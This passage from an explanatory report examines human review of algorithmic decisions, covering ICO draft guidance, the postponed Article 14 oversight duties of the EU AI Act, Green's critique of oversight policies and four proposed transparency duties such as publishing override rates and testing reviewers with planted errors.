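Even the 0.5% does not prove that the manager failed to review the red candidates, who may have been unsuitable. The time spent on each application and the documents opened would be better evidence of review than the override rate. In 2019 the ICO advised reviewers not to "routinely" apply a recommendation. The regulators' test concerns what the reviewer considered and could change, whereas the SCHUFA test concerns how much the outcome depends on the score.

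The UK rules are still developing. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (March 2026) is draft guidance that will inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Hogan Lovells expected the final guidance that summer. The draft treats some recommendations as significant decisions in themselves. One example, cited in Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, is recommendations that nudge teenagers towards content promoting unhealthy eating. But EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the guidance covers too narrow a set of automated decisions.

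### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems as well as their use. Article 14 requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of what the article calls "automation bias", the possible tendency to rely too much on a system, especially when it provides information or recommendations for decisions.

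Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since students in Skitka's flight experiment often followed wrong instructions even after being trained about it. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A supplier could provide a clear warning and a working "reject" button to an office whose staff have no time to heed the warning or use the button.

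These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review reports;
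- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Suppliers that follow official standards are presumed to comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Until the new dates, people in the EU who want to challenge a rubber-stamped recommendation have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

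### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Green argues that such policies rest on an untested assumption that people can reliably do the checking expected of them, when most research suggests they cannot.

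If so, the policies may make things worse. A government can answer criticism of an inaccurate or biased algorithm by promising that a human will make the final decision. The promise makes the tool look acceptable without fixing it. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the clerk who accepted its recommendation.

The evidence for Green's first claim is strong in some settings. In Anthropic's planted-error test, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. But hotline workers in Allegheny County often noticed when a family's risk score was wrongly low. People can sometimes oversee an algorithm, but an agency should not assume that its own staff can. The claim that oversight policies legitimise bad tools is harder to test, because researchers would have to show that agencies adopted tools they would otherwise have rejected.

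Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It must then publish this justification and obtain approval through a democratic public review before using the algorithm. The agency should not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a human reviewer.

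This approach puts the burden of proof on the agency and lets people challenge a tool before it affects thousands of cases. But initial approval would not prevent the agency from changing a threshold later, unless that also required approval. The public might also approve a harsh tool. ICE removed its release recommendation to match an elected president's order, so the public might have supported the change.

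### Keeping a person responsible

Human review may also be justified even if people are no more accurate than algorithms. An applicant may need to explain something the form's designers didn't anticipate, and the explanation is useful only if someone has the power to act on it. The Dutch authority gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, when a reviewer could quickly see that the worker had been at the dentist. The authority also argues that human discretion can protect people's dignity, though it acknowledges that reviewers have their own biases.

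Green agrees that ethical and contextual judgements need people, and does not want governments to leave decisions to algorithms alone. The disagreement is about whether having a reviewer should be enough to justify using a tool. Both views are compatible with a rule that requires a named person to be able to hear an objection and change the result, and requires the agency to show separately that the tool is good enough to use.

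Responsibility should also match what each person controls. It may be fair to blame a clerk who had half an hour to read a file and ignored an obviously forged payslip. But a clerk should not answer for a threshold that a manager chose, or for errors that nobody could find in 48 seconds. The Dutch authority likewise wants the organisation to keep ultimate responsibility instead of leaving it with the reviewer.

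### Four possible duties

Article 22 does not require institutions to publish override rates, test reviewers or announce new thresholds. Lawmakers could add such duties, which would deal with different problems:

| Duty | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish override rates for each kind of recommendation | Reveals one-sided overrides | Does not show how often staff would have agreed anyway |
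| Test reviewers with planted errors | Shows whether they notice wrong recommendations | Does not detect the effect of a new threshold |
| Require equal justification for accepting and rejecting | Removes an incentive to accept | Takes time and invites stock phrases |
| Announce threshold changes | Shows who changed the likely totals, and when | Does not show whether staff follow the new recommendations |

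Institutions that already keep decision logs could publish their override rates with little extra work. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents to the Dutch consultation wanted clear documentation of when reviewers disagree with an algorithm. Publishing the rates would give rejected applicants evidence of how heavily a lender relies on scores. The rates should not come with a target, because a target could make decisions worse.

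Planted errors need more planning, because an office would have to use invented applicants or intercept the result before it affected a real one. It should also plant correct recommendations, to identify clerks who reject everything. If ten clerks each receive two planted errors a month and catch half of them, the office's estimated detection rate after a year has a margin of error of about six percentage points. For a single clerk, with 24 errors, the margin is about 20 points, so the test is much better for evaluating an office than for disciplining an individual.

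Equal justification would change the calculation for Polish caseworkers, in which *b* is the value of a correct decision and *c* the cost of an override. If justifying an acceptance costs *a*, the clerk overrides a recommendation when its probability of being wrong, *p*, satisfies

*p* > ½ + (*c* − *a*)/(2*b*).

If *c* is half of *b*, making the two burdens equal lowers the cut-off from 75% to 50%. Asking for reasons for every override but only a tenth of acceptances lowers it only to 72.5%. Asking for reasons for a random tenth of each would lower it to 50%.

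Sampling also saves time. If each justification takes two minutes to write, justifying 100,000 decisions a year would take about 3,300 hours, and justifying a tenth of them would take about 330. But the office would no longer have written reasons for most of its overrides, and those reasons can help its analysts find faults in the program.

Only the duty to announce threshold changes would directly reveal a decision like the Polish ministry's quiet change of its targets. Before a new rule takes effect, an office could run the old and new versions on last year's files and publish how many recommendations switch in each direction. The welfare office, for example, would announce that 10,000 applicants whom the old rule would have recommended granting would now be recommended for refusal. The law could exempt updates that switch very few recommendations. It could also let the office keep its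 scoring rules confidential where applicants might exploit them, as long as the office published the number of people affected and the name of the official who approved the change.
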